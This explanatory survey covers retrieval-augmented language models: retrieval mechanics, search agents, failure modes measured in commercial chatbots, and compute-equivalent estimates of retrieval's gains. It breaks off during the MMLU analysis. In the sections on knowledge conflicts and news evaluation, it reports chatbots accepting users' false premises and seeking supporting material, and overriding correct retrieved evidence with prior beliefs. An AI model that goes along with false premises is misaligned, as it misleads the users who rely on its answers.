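# Retrieval-augmented language models: what outside sources add to capability, and what that does to evaluation and forecasts

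## How a language model uses outside text

A retrieval-augmented language model is an AI system that looks up text in a collection of documents, or on the web, while it answers a question. A plain language model answers only from what it learned in training. The lookup can bring in yesterday's news, a company's internal files or a fact too obscure for the model to have learned, without any change to the model itself. This makes progress harder to interpret, because when a chatbot answers more questions correctly this year than last, the cause may be a better model, a better search tool or a better collection of documents.

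### Weights, context and the cut-off date

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, software hides a word in a piece of text (often the next word), has the network predict it, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the right word becomes more probable. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom". A network that reliably fills the gap with "pound" has learned a fact, although nobody entered it as a record.

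A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. Guu and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell which facts a network stores or where it stores them, and that storing more facts requires a larger network.

Developers normally leave a model's weights unchanged after training. The training text ends at a date called the knowledge cut-off, usually months before the model's release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives a cut-off of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June 2026, a gap of more than four months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cut-off of 30 April 2026. Moving the cut-off forward requires further training, which takes computing power. Models also have trouble with facts from before the cut-off if the training text seldom mentions them. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024)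 cites evidence that larger models do only slightly better on such "long-tail" knowledge.

Text can also reach a model through its context, which is everything the model receives for one answer or session, including instructions, the user's question, earlier messages and any pasted documents. The model computes each new word from both its weights and its context, so the same weights can produce different answers when the context changes. The text's effect ends with the session unless other software saves it and supplies it again.

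Contexts have become very large. OpenAI lists 1,050,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-6 Astra. But the collections people want to search are far larger, so the text that goes into the context has to be selected.

### How a retriever finds a passage

The collection of text that a model retrieves from is called the datastore. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words each. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) used 1.4 trillion tokens from web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code and other sources. GPT-6 Astra's whole context would hold less than a millionth of that second datastore.

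The retriever is the component that picks passages. The older kind counts the words that the question and the passage share, and gives rare words more weight. It works well when names identify the relevant passage, but does worse when a question and its answer use different words. For example, "Who runs Peru?" shares few words with a sentence about a president taking office in Lima.

Newer retrievers compare embeddings, which are lists of typically several hundred numbers that a small neural network computes from pieces of text. Developers train this network so that texts about the same thing get similar lists. To score a passage against a question, the retriever multiplies their two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A higher total means a closer match.

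Neither embedding-based retrieval nor word matching is best for every task. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their embedding-based retriever with one that counts matching words, their system got much worse at answering questions but better at checking factual claims. They suggested that word matching suits such claims because the claims centre on named people and things.

Software does most of the work in advance, splitting the documents into passages, computing an embedding for each and storing the results in an index. When someone asks a question, the system embeds it, ranks the passages by score and keeps the top few. The index speeds up this search by letting the system skip most of the comparisons. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) could query a datastore of two trillion tokens in ten milliseconds. Some systems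 then rerank the selected passages with a slower and more accurate method. Finally, the system adds the chosen text to the context, and the model writes its answer. Shao and colleagues used three passages per question and put the best one nearest to the question.

A retriever of this kind ranks passages only against each other, so it returns its top three even when none of them contains the answer. The model then has to respond with three irrelevant passages in its input.

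Researchers call a test closed-book if the model gets no outside text and open-book if it does. Lewis and colleagues reported both kinds of score for Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. The best closed-book model in their comparison had 11 billion weights and answered 36.6% correctly. Their open-book system, whose text-writing part had 400 million weights, answered 44.5% correctly. The models and their training differed, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the lookup. An open-book score measures the whole system, including the model, retriever, datastore, tools and instructions.

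### One question, three set-ups

Suppose that in December 2026 someone asks GPT-6 Astra how the number of searches on ChatGPT compares with the number on Google. In early November, Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quoted Adam Fry of OpenAI as putting ChatGPT's search-like queries at "roughly one-fifth" of Google's. The model's training text ends six months before Fry spoke. The rest of this example is a thought experiment based on how the parts operate.

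When the model answers from its weights alone, the context holds only the instructions and the question. The model may give an older estimate, if its training text contained one, make a plausible guess, or reply that it has no current figure. It cannot base any of these replies on Fry's statement. Rewording the question does not supply the missing fact, and a model ten times the size with the same cut-off would also lack it.

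**One lookup in a fixed datastore.** The system embeds the question, fetches the closest passages and generates one answer. Only the context has changed, not the model's weights, so whether retrieval helps depends on what the datastore contains. The 2018 Wikipedia predates ChatGPT, so the retriever would return something about Google or about search engines in general. The newest web pages in the datastore of Shao and colleagues date from 2023. Those could do more harm than good here, because the model might treat an early estimate of ChatGPT's traffic as evidence. If someone adds Schwartz's article to the datastore, the same model can read the right figure from it.

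Lewis and colleagues ran an experiment of this form. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had a new holder in December 2018 compared with December 2016. They then asked a single trained system questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?", once with a Wikipedia index from each date and with the same weights both times. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. On this kind of question, nearly all of the system's success depended on which year's Wikipedia it had.

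A search agent is a model that writes its own queries, opens pages and decides when to stop, over many steps. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early one that searched the live web. At each step the model receives the question, a summary of its progress and the text of the current page. It must reply with a single command: run a search, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, quote a passage or finish. Ordinary software carries out the command, adds any quoted passage to a list of references and prepares the next context. Browsing ends when the model gives the finish command or reaches a limit on the number of actions or the length of the references. The model then receives the question and the saved quotations, and writes its answer from them.

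For the ChatGPT question, a first search would probably find the one-fifth figure, and a second could find the qualifications. Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, noted that OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and that traffic data give a different picture. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* adds that OpenAI has not explained how it compared the figures. A good agent would answer "about a fifth, by OpenAI's own count", which is better than the bare number. A single lookup would produce that answer only if the passages with the figure and the qualifications happened to rank at the top together.

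The model's weights still don't change while the agent works, but the context changes at every step, and the web changes between runs. A question asked in December may bring up different pages in January, so nobody can repeat the December run exactly unless someone saved the pages it used.

The weights stay fixed during the search, but they may not be the original model's weights. Nakano and colleagues first trained their model on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. They then used around 16,000 human comparisons of answers to train a second model, which picked the best of several attempts. Part of the system's skill in finding facts on the web therefore came from extra training.

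### History

Asai and colleagues trace retrieval-augmented language models to DrQA, a 2017 system that combined a word-matching search engine with a neural network that read the results. In 2020 REALM made retrieval part of a language model's initial training, and Lewis and colleagues introduced RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, which wrote free-form answers instead of copying out a phrase. In December 2021 RETRO, by Borgeaud and colleagues, fed passages from a datastore of trillions of tokens into the inner layers of the network, while WebGPT gave a model a text-only browser and Microsoft's Bing. In 2022 *Atlas*, by Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, showed that a retrieval-augmented model could learn new tasks from a few dozen examples, with a document index that its developers could update separately. Meanwhile, many developers stopped building special networks and pasted retrieved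 text into the context of existing models. Commercial deep-research agents spread in 2025. OpenAI's ran on an early version of its o3 model. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the model learned to search, click, scroll and interpret files through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with graded results.

### Built-in search in late 2026

Ordinary chatbots now have built-in search, but they do not use it for every answer. According to Search Engine Land's report on a study by the marketing-data firm Semrush, ChatGPT answers from its training by default and searches when a user asks for sources, when the question concerns recent events, or when the model lacks confidence.

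Estimates of how often ChatGPT uses search vary widely. In Semrush's data, the share of sessions with search switched on ranged from 15% to 66.3% between October 2024 and February 2026, and fell in each of the last four months. Graphite's *Do Not Force Search in Prompt Tracking* cites a figure of 7% for the share of American ChatGPT responses that include citations. Graphite itself found that 58% of responses to prompts asking for a comparison of entities used search in August 2026. These figures are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many responses and a response can use search without citing anything. They do suggest that ChatGPT often searches for one question and answers the next without searching. Testers could force it to search every time, but Graphite found that this changes the answers.

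### Three questions about such systems

Researchers can measure how much retrieval adds by estimating how much more training a model without it would need to reach the same score. This is easier to compare with other kinds of progress than a percentage gain on one test. The measure makes sense because retrieval and training are partly substitutes. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) presents REALM, RETRO and Atlas as signs that developers can move knowledge out of the weights and into an external store.

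Answering the question about ChatGPT and Google adds nothing to the agent's weights, so its next session will do as well only if the search tool still works and the pages are still there. A maintained datastore is more reliable, though it too can go out of date or disappear.

Web access can make a language model's test score too low or too high. OpenAI's deep-research agent scored 86% on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, compared with 55% for the company's earlier o1 model. When OpenAI checked the agent's apparent errors, it found that some of the answers were right and the answer key was wrong. For example, the agent could correctly list more of a well-known person's children than the key did, because the key was out of date. Web access can also inflate a score if the system finds the test's answers while it searches.

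## Ways of adding retrieval, and how they fail

A system can combine retrieved text with the model's finished prediction, feed it into the middle of the network, or put it into the context before the model starts writing. Most chatbots do the last of these. The older designs are still useful for understanding chatbots, because two of those designs have an explicit number for how much the system relies on its sources. A chatbot has no such number, and several of its failures come from relying on a source too much or too little.

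### Mixing two predictions

The simplest design leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its output. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, called their version kNN-LM, after the "k nearest neighbours" it looks up. They ran a trained model once over a collection of text and saved an entry for each word, pairing it with the model's internal embedding of the text before it.

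When the model has to predict a word, the system embeds the text so far and finds the entries with the closest embeddings (1,024 of them in the experiments). Each of these neighbours votes for its stored word with a weight of e^(−d), where d is its distance, and the system scales the votes so that they add up to one. It then mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

p(word) = λ · p_kNN(word) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(word)

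Here p_LM is the model's probability, p_kNN is the probability based on the neighbours, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose by testing several values on held-out text.

Suppose the text so far is "In 1853 Dickens published". The right next word is "Bleak", for *Bleak House*, but the model gives it a probability of 0.10 and gives "Great" 0.20, for *Great Expectations*, which came out in 1861. The system finds three neighbours. Two are about Dickens in 1853, lie at distances 1 and 2, and continue with "Bleak". The third is about Thackeray, lies at distance 3, and continues with "Vanity". Their weights are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, so "Bleak" gets 0.51 / 0.56 = 0.91 of the total weight. With λ at 0.25, the mixed probability of "Bleak" is 0.25 × 0.91 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30. No neighbour continues with "Great", so its probability falls to 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15, which makes "Bleak"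 the more likely of the two.

The idea is that recognising similar contexts is easier than knowing what comes next. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that an English speaker can tell that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" should have the same continuations without being able to name one.

A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Training the same kind of model on all three billion tokens lowered it to 15.17. Keeping the small-data model and giving it a datastore of the three billion tokens lowered it to 13.73, so looking the text up worked better than training on it. The lookup helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts.

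When the subject matter changed, however, training on the new text worked better than retrieving from it. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on a collection of books. Adding a datastore of books reduced this to 20.47, but a model trained on books reached 11.89. The best value of λ also rose from 0.25 on familiar text to 0.65 on the books, so the neighbours needed more weight when the text was less familiar to the model. The weakness of kNN-LM is that it uses the same λ for every word, regardless of how useful the neighbours found for that word are.

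### Averaging over documents

RAG, the 2020 system by Lewis and colleagues, sets the weights separately for each question. Its retriever turns the passages' scores into probabilities, written p(z|x) for passage z and question x. The text-writing model then reads the question together with one passage at a time and computes p(y|x,z), the probability of answer y given that passage. The overall probability of an answer is a weighted average over the top few passages:

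p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x,z)

Take the question "Who is the President of Peru?", asked in late 2018. Pedro Pablo Kuczynski had resigned that March, and Martín Vizcarra had taken over. Suppose the retriever finds a new passage about Vizcarra, with probability 0.6, and an old one about Kuczynski, with probability 0.4. After reading the new passage, the model gives "Vizcarra" 0.9 and "Kuczynski" 0.05. After reading the old one, it gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The totals are:

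- Vizcarra: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58
- Kuczynski: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.35

If the retriever had weighted the old passage 0.7 and the other 0.3, the probability of Vizcarra would have dropped to 0.34, and the system would have answered Kuczynski, with a probability of about 0.58. That answer would have been wrong even though the model read both passages just as well as before.

Lewis and colleagues also built a version that averages the passages' predictions at each word, which helps when an answer draws on several passages. For example, a two-word answer might have one word in each of two equally weighted passages, with each passage giving its own word a probability of 0.9 and the other word 0.1. Averaging over whole answers gives the answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09, while averaging at each word gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

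In one example, the system wrote a quiz question about Hemingway using one passage that mentioned *A Farewell to Arms* and another that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*. It relied on the matching passage for the start of each title, but on no particular passage for the rest. Once the text-writing model had "The Sun" as a cue from the passage, it could complete "The Sun Also Rises" from its own weights.

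The training data did not label which passages were useful. The retriever's probabilities are part of the formula for an answer's probability, so training the system to make right answers more probable also raises the scores of passages that lead to them. Lewis and colleagues trained only the part of the retriever that embeds questions, because changing the passage embeddings would have meant rebuilding the index. When they froze the retriever completely, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 44.0% to 41.2%.

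### Feeding text into the inner layers

RETRO, by Borgeaud and colleagues, adds retrieved text partway through the model's computation. It divides the text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it searches the datastore for similar chunks and fetches each one along with the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document, which show how a similar passage continued.

A small extra network then converts the fetched text into lists of numbers. It processes each neighbour separately because, as *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) explains, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. Attention is the step in which a language model updates its representation of each token with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. RETRO adds a second kind of attention, which draws on the retrieved neighbours, at every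 third layer starting with the sixth.

The system uses the neighbours found for one chunk directly only when predicting the next chunk. The first chunk therefore gets no help from retrieval, and the system never searches with words it has yet to predict. During training, Borgeaud and colleagues also excluded neighbours from the same document, which might have contained the text to be predicted.

RETRO learns during training how much to take from its neighbours, instead of using λ, and the amount can differ from one token to the next. This requires a special network, trained from scratch or at least trained further. Borgeaud and colleagues compared the benefit to making the model about ten times larger. The benefit grew as they supplied more neighbours, up to about 40, then began to shrink, perhaps because the later neighbours were a poorer match.

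### Pasting documents into the context

Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, thought the need for special architectures had kept retrieval from being widely used. Their alternative, In-Context RALM, puts the retrieved document before the text and runs an ordinary model on both. The model then computes p(next word | document + text so far) instead of p(next word | text so far), with the same weights. This works even for customers who can reach a model only through a company's API.

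Results depend on how often the model searches and what it uses as the query. Ram and colleagues got their best results by searching again every four tokens and using only the last 32 tokens as the query, because a longer query diluted the most relevant words. But frequent searching takes a lot of computation. A model's internal representation of each token depends on everything before it, so when a new document is added at the front, the model has to process all the later text again. RETRO avoids this reprocessing because it reads its retrieved neighbours through cross-attention instead of placing them before the text.

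On Wikipedia text, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 345 million weights reached a perplexity of 21.5 with retrieval. A version with 762 million weights and no retrieval scored 22.0, which is slightly worse. Retrieval improved the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA from 9.9 to 8.8, but the 33-billion version only from 6.3 to 6.1. A plausible reason is that the larger LLaMA had already learned more of Wikipedia. This can't be a general rule about larger models, though, since Meta's OPT model with 6.7 billion weights matched the 66-billion version once the smaller model had retrieval.

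Pasting passages into the context also removes the last explicit control over how much the model relies on each one. RAG at least gives a doubtful passage a low weight, whereas a pasted passage is just more text, and its effect depends on how the model normally processes text.

### Agents trained to search

All of these systems search automatically, using the question or the latest words as the query. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained a model to decide for itself when to search and what to ask. It works in a loop:

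1. The model writes out its reasoning about the question.
2. If it lacks some information, it writes a search query between two special markers.
3. Ordinary software detects the closing marker, runs the search and adds the top three passages to the context.
4. The model reasons again with the passages in view, and then either searches again or writes an answer between another pair of markers.

The loop ends when the model answers or reaches a limit on its number of actions. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a note that the action was wrong and lets it try again.

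The model is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't, and with no separate credit for sensible queries. It makes many attempts, and the training algorithm makes the words in better-than-expected attempts more probable and the words in worse ones less probable. Good queries become more common because they tend to lead to right answers. For about the first 100 steps, the model mostly learned to cut filler from its responses. After that, it searched more and more often.

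Each attempt contains the model's own words and the retrieved passages. Jin and colleagues leave the passages out of the training loss, the quantity that determines how the weights change. The model still reads the passages, but the algorithm does not adjust the weights to make them more or less probable. Suppose an attempt contains 60 words by the model and 300 from Wikipedia. If the loss included every word, five-sixths of its terms would come from Wikipedia, and a right answer would train the model to reproduce whatever the search engine had returned.

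Developers of similar agents also leave retrieved text out of the training loss. *R1-Searcher* (2025) treats the documents as observations of the outside world, which the model is not supposed to generate. *R-Search* (2025) warns of noise in the training signal, but keeps in the loss any evidence that the model has written out in its own words. When Jin and colleagues tested the choice directly, their agent averaged 0.431 across seven question sets with the retrieved words left out of the loss, and 0.343 with them included.

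The comparison with other methods used Qwen2.5 models with seven billion weights and the same training questions, and all the searching systems had the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The average scores were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.181 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 0.276 |
| One lookup, no training | 0.304 |
| Search-R1 | 0.431 |

Models with three billion parameters gained less, going from 0.270 with one lookup to 0.325 with the better version of Search-R1. On one set of multi-step questions, an untrained agent of the same size, given only instructions to search, beat both trained versions.

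This training stores the skill of searching in the weights, but not the facts the agent finds. If someone deletes the datastore, the agent can still break a question into parts and write queries, but it no longer has the passages. The skill also carried over to new questions. Jin and colleagues trained on two of the seven question sets, and the larger agent beat the single lookup on the other five as well. All these tests used the same Wikipedia and retriever, so they show less about how the skill would carry over to a different search engine.

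The separation is probably imperfect. The model writes the final answer itself, so the answer counts in the loss, and training on a question may make the model slightly more likely to recall that answer without retrieval. The evidence that R-Search keeps in the loss may have the same effect. This would affect only facts that came up in training.

### When the right page is not found

Commercial chatbots fail mostly at the search stage, at least on news. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six of them daily from 9 to 22 February 2026. They wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC reports in six languages, each about a specific detail such as a figure or a place. Accuracy ranged from 69.0% for the old GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

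Search accounted for much of this. On the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service, accuracy was 89–97% with search and 51–61% without it. Random guessing would score 20%. Out of 25 questions a day, xAI's Grok 4 averaged fewer than one error with search and about twelve without it.

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the chatbots' 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right topic but with different details. Only 3.3% of the errors came from misreading the correct source.

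One near miss came from a Hindi question about Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC Hindi article put it at 7%, but the chatbots found and answered from English-language maritime sources, which gave 10–12%. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where the average score was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Some of the gap may come from the test itself, since the queries came from American servers and BBC Hindi runs more local stories, which were harder in every language.

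The answer key came from one article, so an "error" could be a reasonable answer from another source, and the 10–12% figure may be no worse than the 7%. All three sorting models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. The multiple-choice format also raised the chatbots' scores. In a one-day check, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% when they had to answer in their own words.

A search can also fail because the model wrote a poor query, even if the search engine is good. *Critic-R* (Alam, Salemi and Zamani, 2026) tested this with Search-R1 agents. After each search, a second model, the critic, read the agent's reasoning to judge whether the passages had given it what it needed. If not, the critic rewrote the query and the system discarded the failed passages. With the same retriever, the largest agent's average score on four sets of multi-step questions rose from 0.347 to 0.390. A critic no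 larger than the agent raised it to 0.381, so a bigger model's extra knowledge explains little of the gain. Better queries were probably the main cause, although keeping useless passages out of the context may also have helped.

Rewriting queries can't fix every failure, because some come from the retriever. Alam and colleagues cite an experiment from another 2026 project, CoSearch, in which guaranteeing that the agent received the correct documents raised its scores by more than a tenth.

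An agent can also search until it runs out of time. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a benchmark of geography questions in many languages, sets a budget for each question. With retrieval, the Qwen models and GLM-4.7-Flash used up the whole budget in 74–96% of cases on one group of answerable questions. A score that counts these cases as wrong answers partly measures whether the agent stops searching in time.

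### When the model finds the answer and ignores it

In 8.2% of the errors in the news study, the chatbot had the evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. Suzgun and colleagues single out Gemini 3 Pro, for which such overrides made up 21.2% of errors, compared with 5.8–9.7% for the others. Gemini 3 Pro was 93.7% accurate, so it got about 130 of 2,100 questions wrong, about 28 of them through overrides. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 were slightly more accurate and made at most about ten such errors each, so Gemini 3 Pro does stand out among the best chatbots. The contrast with GPT-5 is less clear, because by the same calculation GPT-5 made between 18 and 31 such errors. They are a small share of its total only because it made so many other mistakes.

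The count also excludes all cases where the model was right to ignore what it had found. A model that never overrode its sources would repeat their mistakes, so the 8.2% shows that overriding sometimes goes wrong, but not that models should do it less.

Some errors arose even later, and better retrieval would not fix them. In 9.2% of the errors, the chatbot had found the correct information but answered in a form that the scoring software could not read. Occasionally, a chatbot stated the right fact in its reasoning but then picked the wrong letter.

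### When retrieved text misleads

Adding documents can make answers worse even when the documents are accurate. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026) gives the clearest recent example. The benchmark has 765 multiple-choice questions about laboratory safety, 632 of them text-only, and 404 written scenarios in which a model must spot hazards or predict the consequences of unsafe actions.

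Zhou and colleagues built a datastore from authoritative safety documents, including guidance from the World Health Organization and the American workplace-safety regulator. For each question, the system retrieved the two best-matching chunks, cut each to 500 tokens, and put them before the question. Most models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, became less accurate, with declines on both the factual questions and the scenarios. A few open-weight models improved on some tasks, but none improved on all of them.

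This is surprising because the datastore should have suited the test unusually well. Zhou and colleagues wrote the multiple-choice questions from the same safety documents used in the datastore.

They suggest that the cause is "contextual distraction", in which correct but general safety advice draws the model away from the subtle details that decide a particular case. This is a hypothesis, and retrieval failure could explain part of the result. When they tried ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that uses retrieval among other tools, they attributed its slightly lower multiple-choice scores to searches that missed relevant information, since a short question can touch on several topics. A test to separate the two explanations would compare scores when the model is given the retrieved chunks, the exact passage behind each question, or unrelated text of the same length. If the exact passage also lowered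 scores, distraction would be the better explanation.

Another of their experiments fits the idea that extra text helps only a model that needs it. They gave the models short hints about each question's topic, averaging 139 tokens. GPT-4o had written the hints without seeing the question. The hints raised the accuracy of Vicuna 13B, a weak open model, by almost 23 percentage points in one set-up, but they made little difference to the strong commercial models or slightly lowered their scores. A model that already knows the material gains little from a general reminder, and the extra text can still distract it.

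The size of the effect in current systems is unknown. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a blog post about the study, notes that the journal received the manuscript in May 2025, so the models were a generation old when the study appeared. The retrieval method was also basic, with one automatic search per question and no way to reject a bad result. A search agent can search again or ignore what it found. The post recommends having the model answer first, then retrieve sources and reconcile its answer with them, which would make retrieval a check on the answer.

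### When the document contradicts the model

Sometimes a retrieved document contradicts what the model learned in training, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. No fixed rule resolves these conflicts, because the model should usually follow a document that reports recent news but rely on its training when the document contains an error.

RAG follows its documents closely. In the experiment with world leaders, the knowledge stored in its weights did little to make up for an index from the wrong year. Lewis and colleagues had trained RAG to answer from retrieved passages. A general chatbot has had much broader training, and its behaviour is harder to predict.

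In one question from the news study, the answer key followed a BBC article that gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, or about 4,020 kilometres. The standard figure is 4,096 kilometres. Both figures were among the options, so a chatbot that chose the standard one lost the point. Its answer was correct about the border but didn't match the article, so a test of factual accuracy would score it differently from a test of how well a chatbot uses the evidence.

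The user's question can also contradict the documents. Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of a set of news questions, for example by crediting a statistic to the wrong organisation, and added the option "insufficient information to answer". Four chatbots that had scored 88–96% on normal questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered questions. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. The chatbots tended to accept the user's version and look for material that fitted it, so their searches could end up supporting the false premise.

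Chatbots that noticed a false premise did not always answer correctly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught 78% of the altered facts but answered only 46% of the questions correctly, because it then failed to find the true version or still chose the wrong option. Grok 4 caught only 59% but answered more questions correctly, because its searches often turned up the correct facts anyway. The test had only 100 English questions per chatbot, all written to mislead, so the scores are weak evidence of how often ordinary users run into the problem.

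## Measuring the gain from retrieval in training compute

A gain of ten percentage points on a trivia test and a drop of two points in perplexity are improvements on different scales. To compare them, researchers convert each into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual estimate is six operations per weight for every training token, with two for making the prediction and four for working out how to adjust the weights. A model with 6.4 billion weights that trains on 147 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 6.4 billion × 147 billion = 5.6 × 10²¹ operations.

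Language models without retrieval improve fairly predictably as developers use more compute to train them, so we can measure the gain from retrieval in training compute. If a model with retrieval scores as well on a test as a model without it that had five times the training compute, retrieval was worth a fivefold increase in training compute on that test.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called this factor the compute-equivalent gain. For retrieval, the calculation has four steps:

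1. Train a plain model with compute C and measure its score, p.
2. Add retrieval to a model trained with the same compute and measure the new score, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a plain model would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The compute in steps 1 and 3 should be the least that can reach the score. Developers can use more than that, for example by training a huge model on too little text. If the large plain models in a comparison were trained wastefully, C′ comes out too high and retrieval looks better than it is.

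The third step is the difficult one, because usually nobody has trained a plain model that scores exactly p*. Researchers with enough plain models can fit a curve of score against compute and read C′ off it. With only a few, they can look for a small model with retrieval that beats a larger plain one. If the larger model used 20 times the training compute, the gain is at least a factor of 20. It could be much more, since the comparison doesn't show how much compute a plain model would need to match the small model's score.

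Some questions have no C′, such as those about events after the training text ends. Davidson and colleagues note that the ratio is also meaningless for agents that run code or browse the web when no plain model can do the task.

### The 2023 estimates

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They took results from published papers and mostly obtained lower bounds.

Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was above 20. Retrieval accounts for only part of that gain, because the calculator and calendar don't retrieve information. On question answering, Toolformer beat a version of Meta's OPT trained with seven times the compute,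 a gain above 7. It gained almost nothing on translation, despite having a translation tool.

The estimate for WebGPT, more than 13, comes from comparing two ways of improving a model that already has a browser, not from comparing models with and without one. Nakano and colleagues found that giving the browsing model eight times as many human demonstrations helped more than increasing its size from 13 billion weights to 175 billion, and 175 / 13 is about 13. A separate estimate, more than 220, comes from comparing WebGPT with plain GPT-3 on a test called TruthfulQA, but that version of WebGPT also wrote several answers and submitted the best one. The test asks about popular misconceptions, and a larger model may pick up more of those from its training text. If extra training barely raises the score, even a modest improvement from browsing will translate into a very large estimate of compute.

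The third estimate comes from the RETRO project, in which Borgeaud and colleagues also added retrieval to models they had already trained. On Wikitext103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a model with 172 million weights predicted text better with retrieval than a model with 7.5 billion weights did without it. Both had trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger model used about 43 times as much training compute, in proportion to its size. It was the largest plain model in the experiment, so the true ratio could be higher. On ordinary web text, similar comparisons gave ratios of 8 and 17. On two other datasets, retrieval made almost no difference.

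Each of these figures is a lower bound only for the test it came from. As estimates of the gain from retrieval in general, they are probably too high, because Davidson and colleagues normally kept the highest figure they could find for each test. They also warn that researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does best.

The plain models can also be a poor baseline. Davidson and colleagues first estimated gains above 9 on many tests for chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. They used Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. When they repeated the exercise with other models on eight other sets of results, seven of the gains were between 1.2 and 2, and the eighth was meaningless because the larger plain model did worse than the smaller one. GPT-3 was also trained on too little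 text for its size, with fewer than two tokens per weight, whereas developers now often use 20 or more.

The extra training needed to add retrieval took about 0.1% of the original training compute for Toolformer, 0.01% for WebGPT and at most 3.3% for RETRO. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of the same study, estimates that the typical gain across all the techniques is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 5 to 30, but most of those techniques don't involve retrieval.

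### Looking up the training data again

In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) ran the controlled experiment that the 2023 estimates lacked. They trained five plain models, with 6.4 to 77.8 billion weights, at about 20 tokens per weight. The training text, about 1.2 trillion tokens, came from two large web collections, scientific papers, Wikipedia, the Stack Exchange forums and several collections of mathematics. They then used the same text as the datastore, so retrieval would have added nothing if training had taught the models everything useful in it.

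Their main test was MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. The scores and multipliers were:

| Training compute | Plain model | With retrieval | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.64 × 10²¹ | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.28 |
| 1.90 × 10²² | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.17 |
| 7.04 × 10²² | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.74 |
| 1.74 × 10²³ | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.23 |
| 7.34 × 10²³ | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.88 |

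The average is 4.86. To get these numbers, Fang and colleagues fitted a curve to the five plain models:

score = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + e^(−0.7968·z)), where z = log₁₀(C / (2.48 × 10²²))

A model that guesses at random scores 0.25. The curve's maximum is 0.25 + 0.6907 ≈ 0.94, the paper's figure for the highest achievable score.

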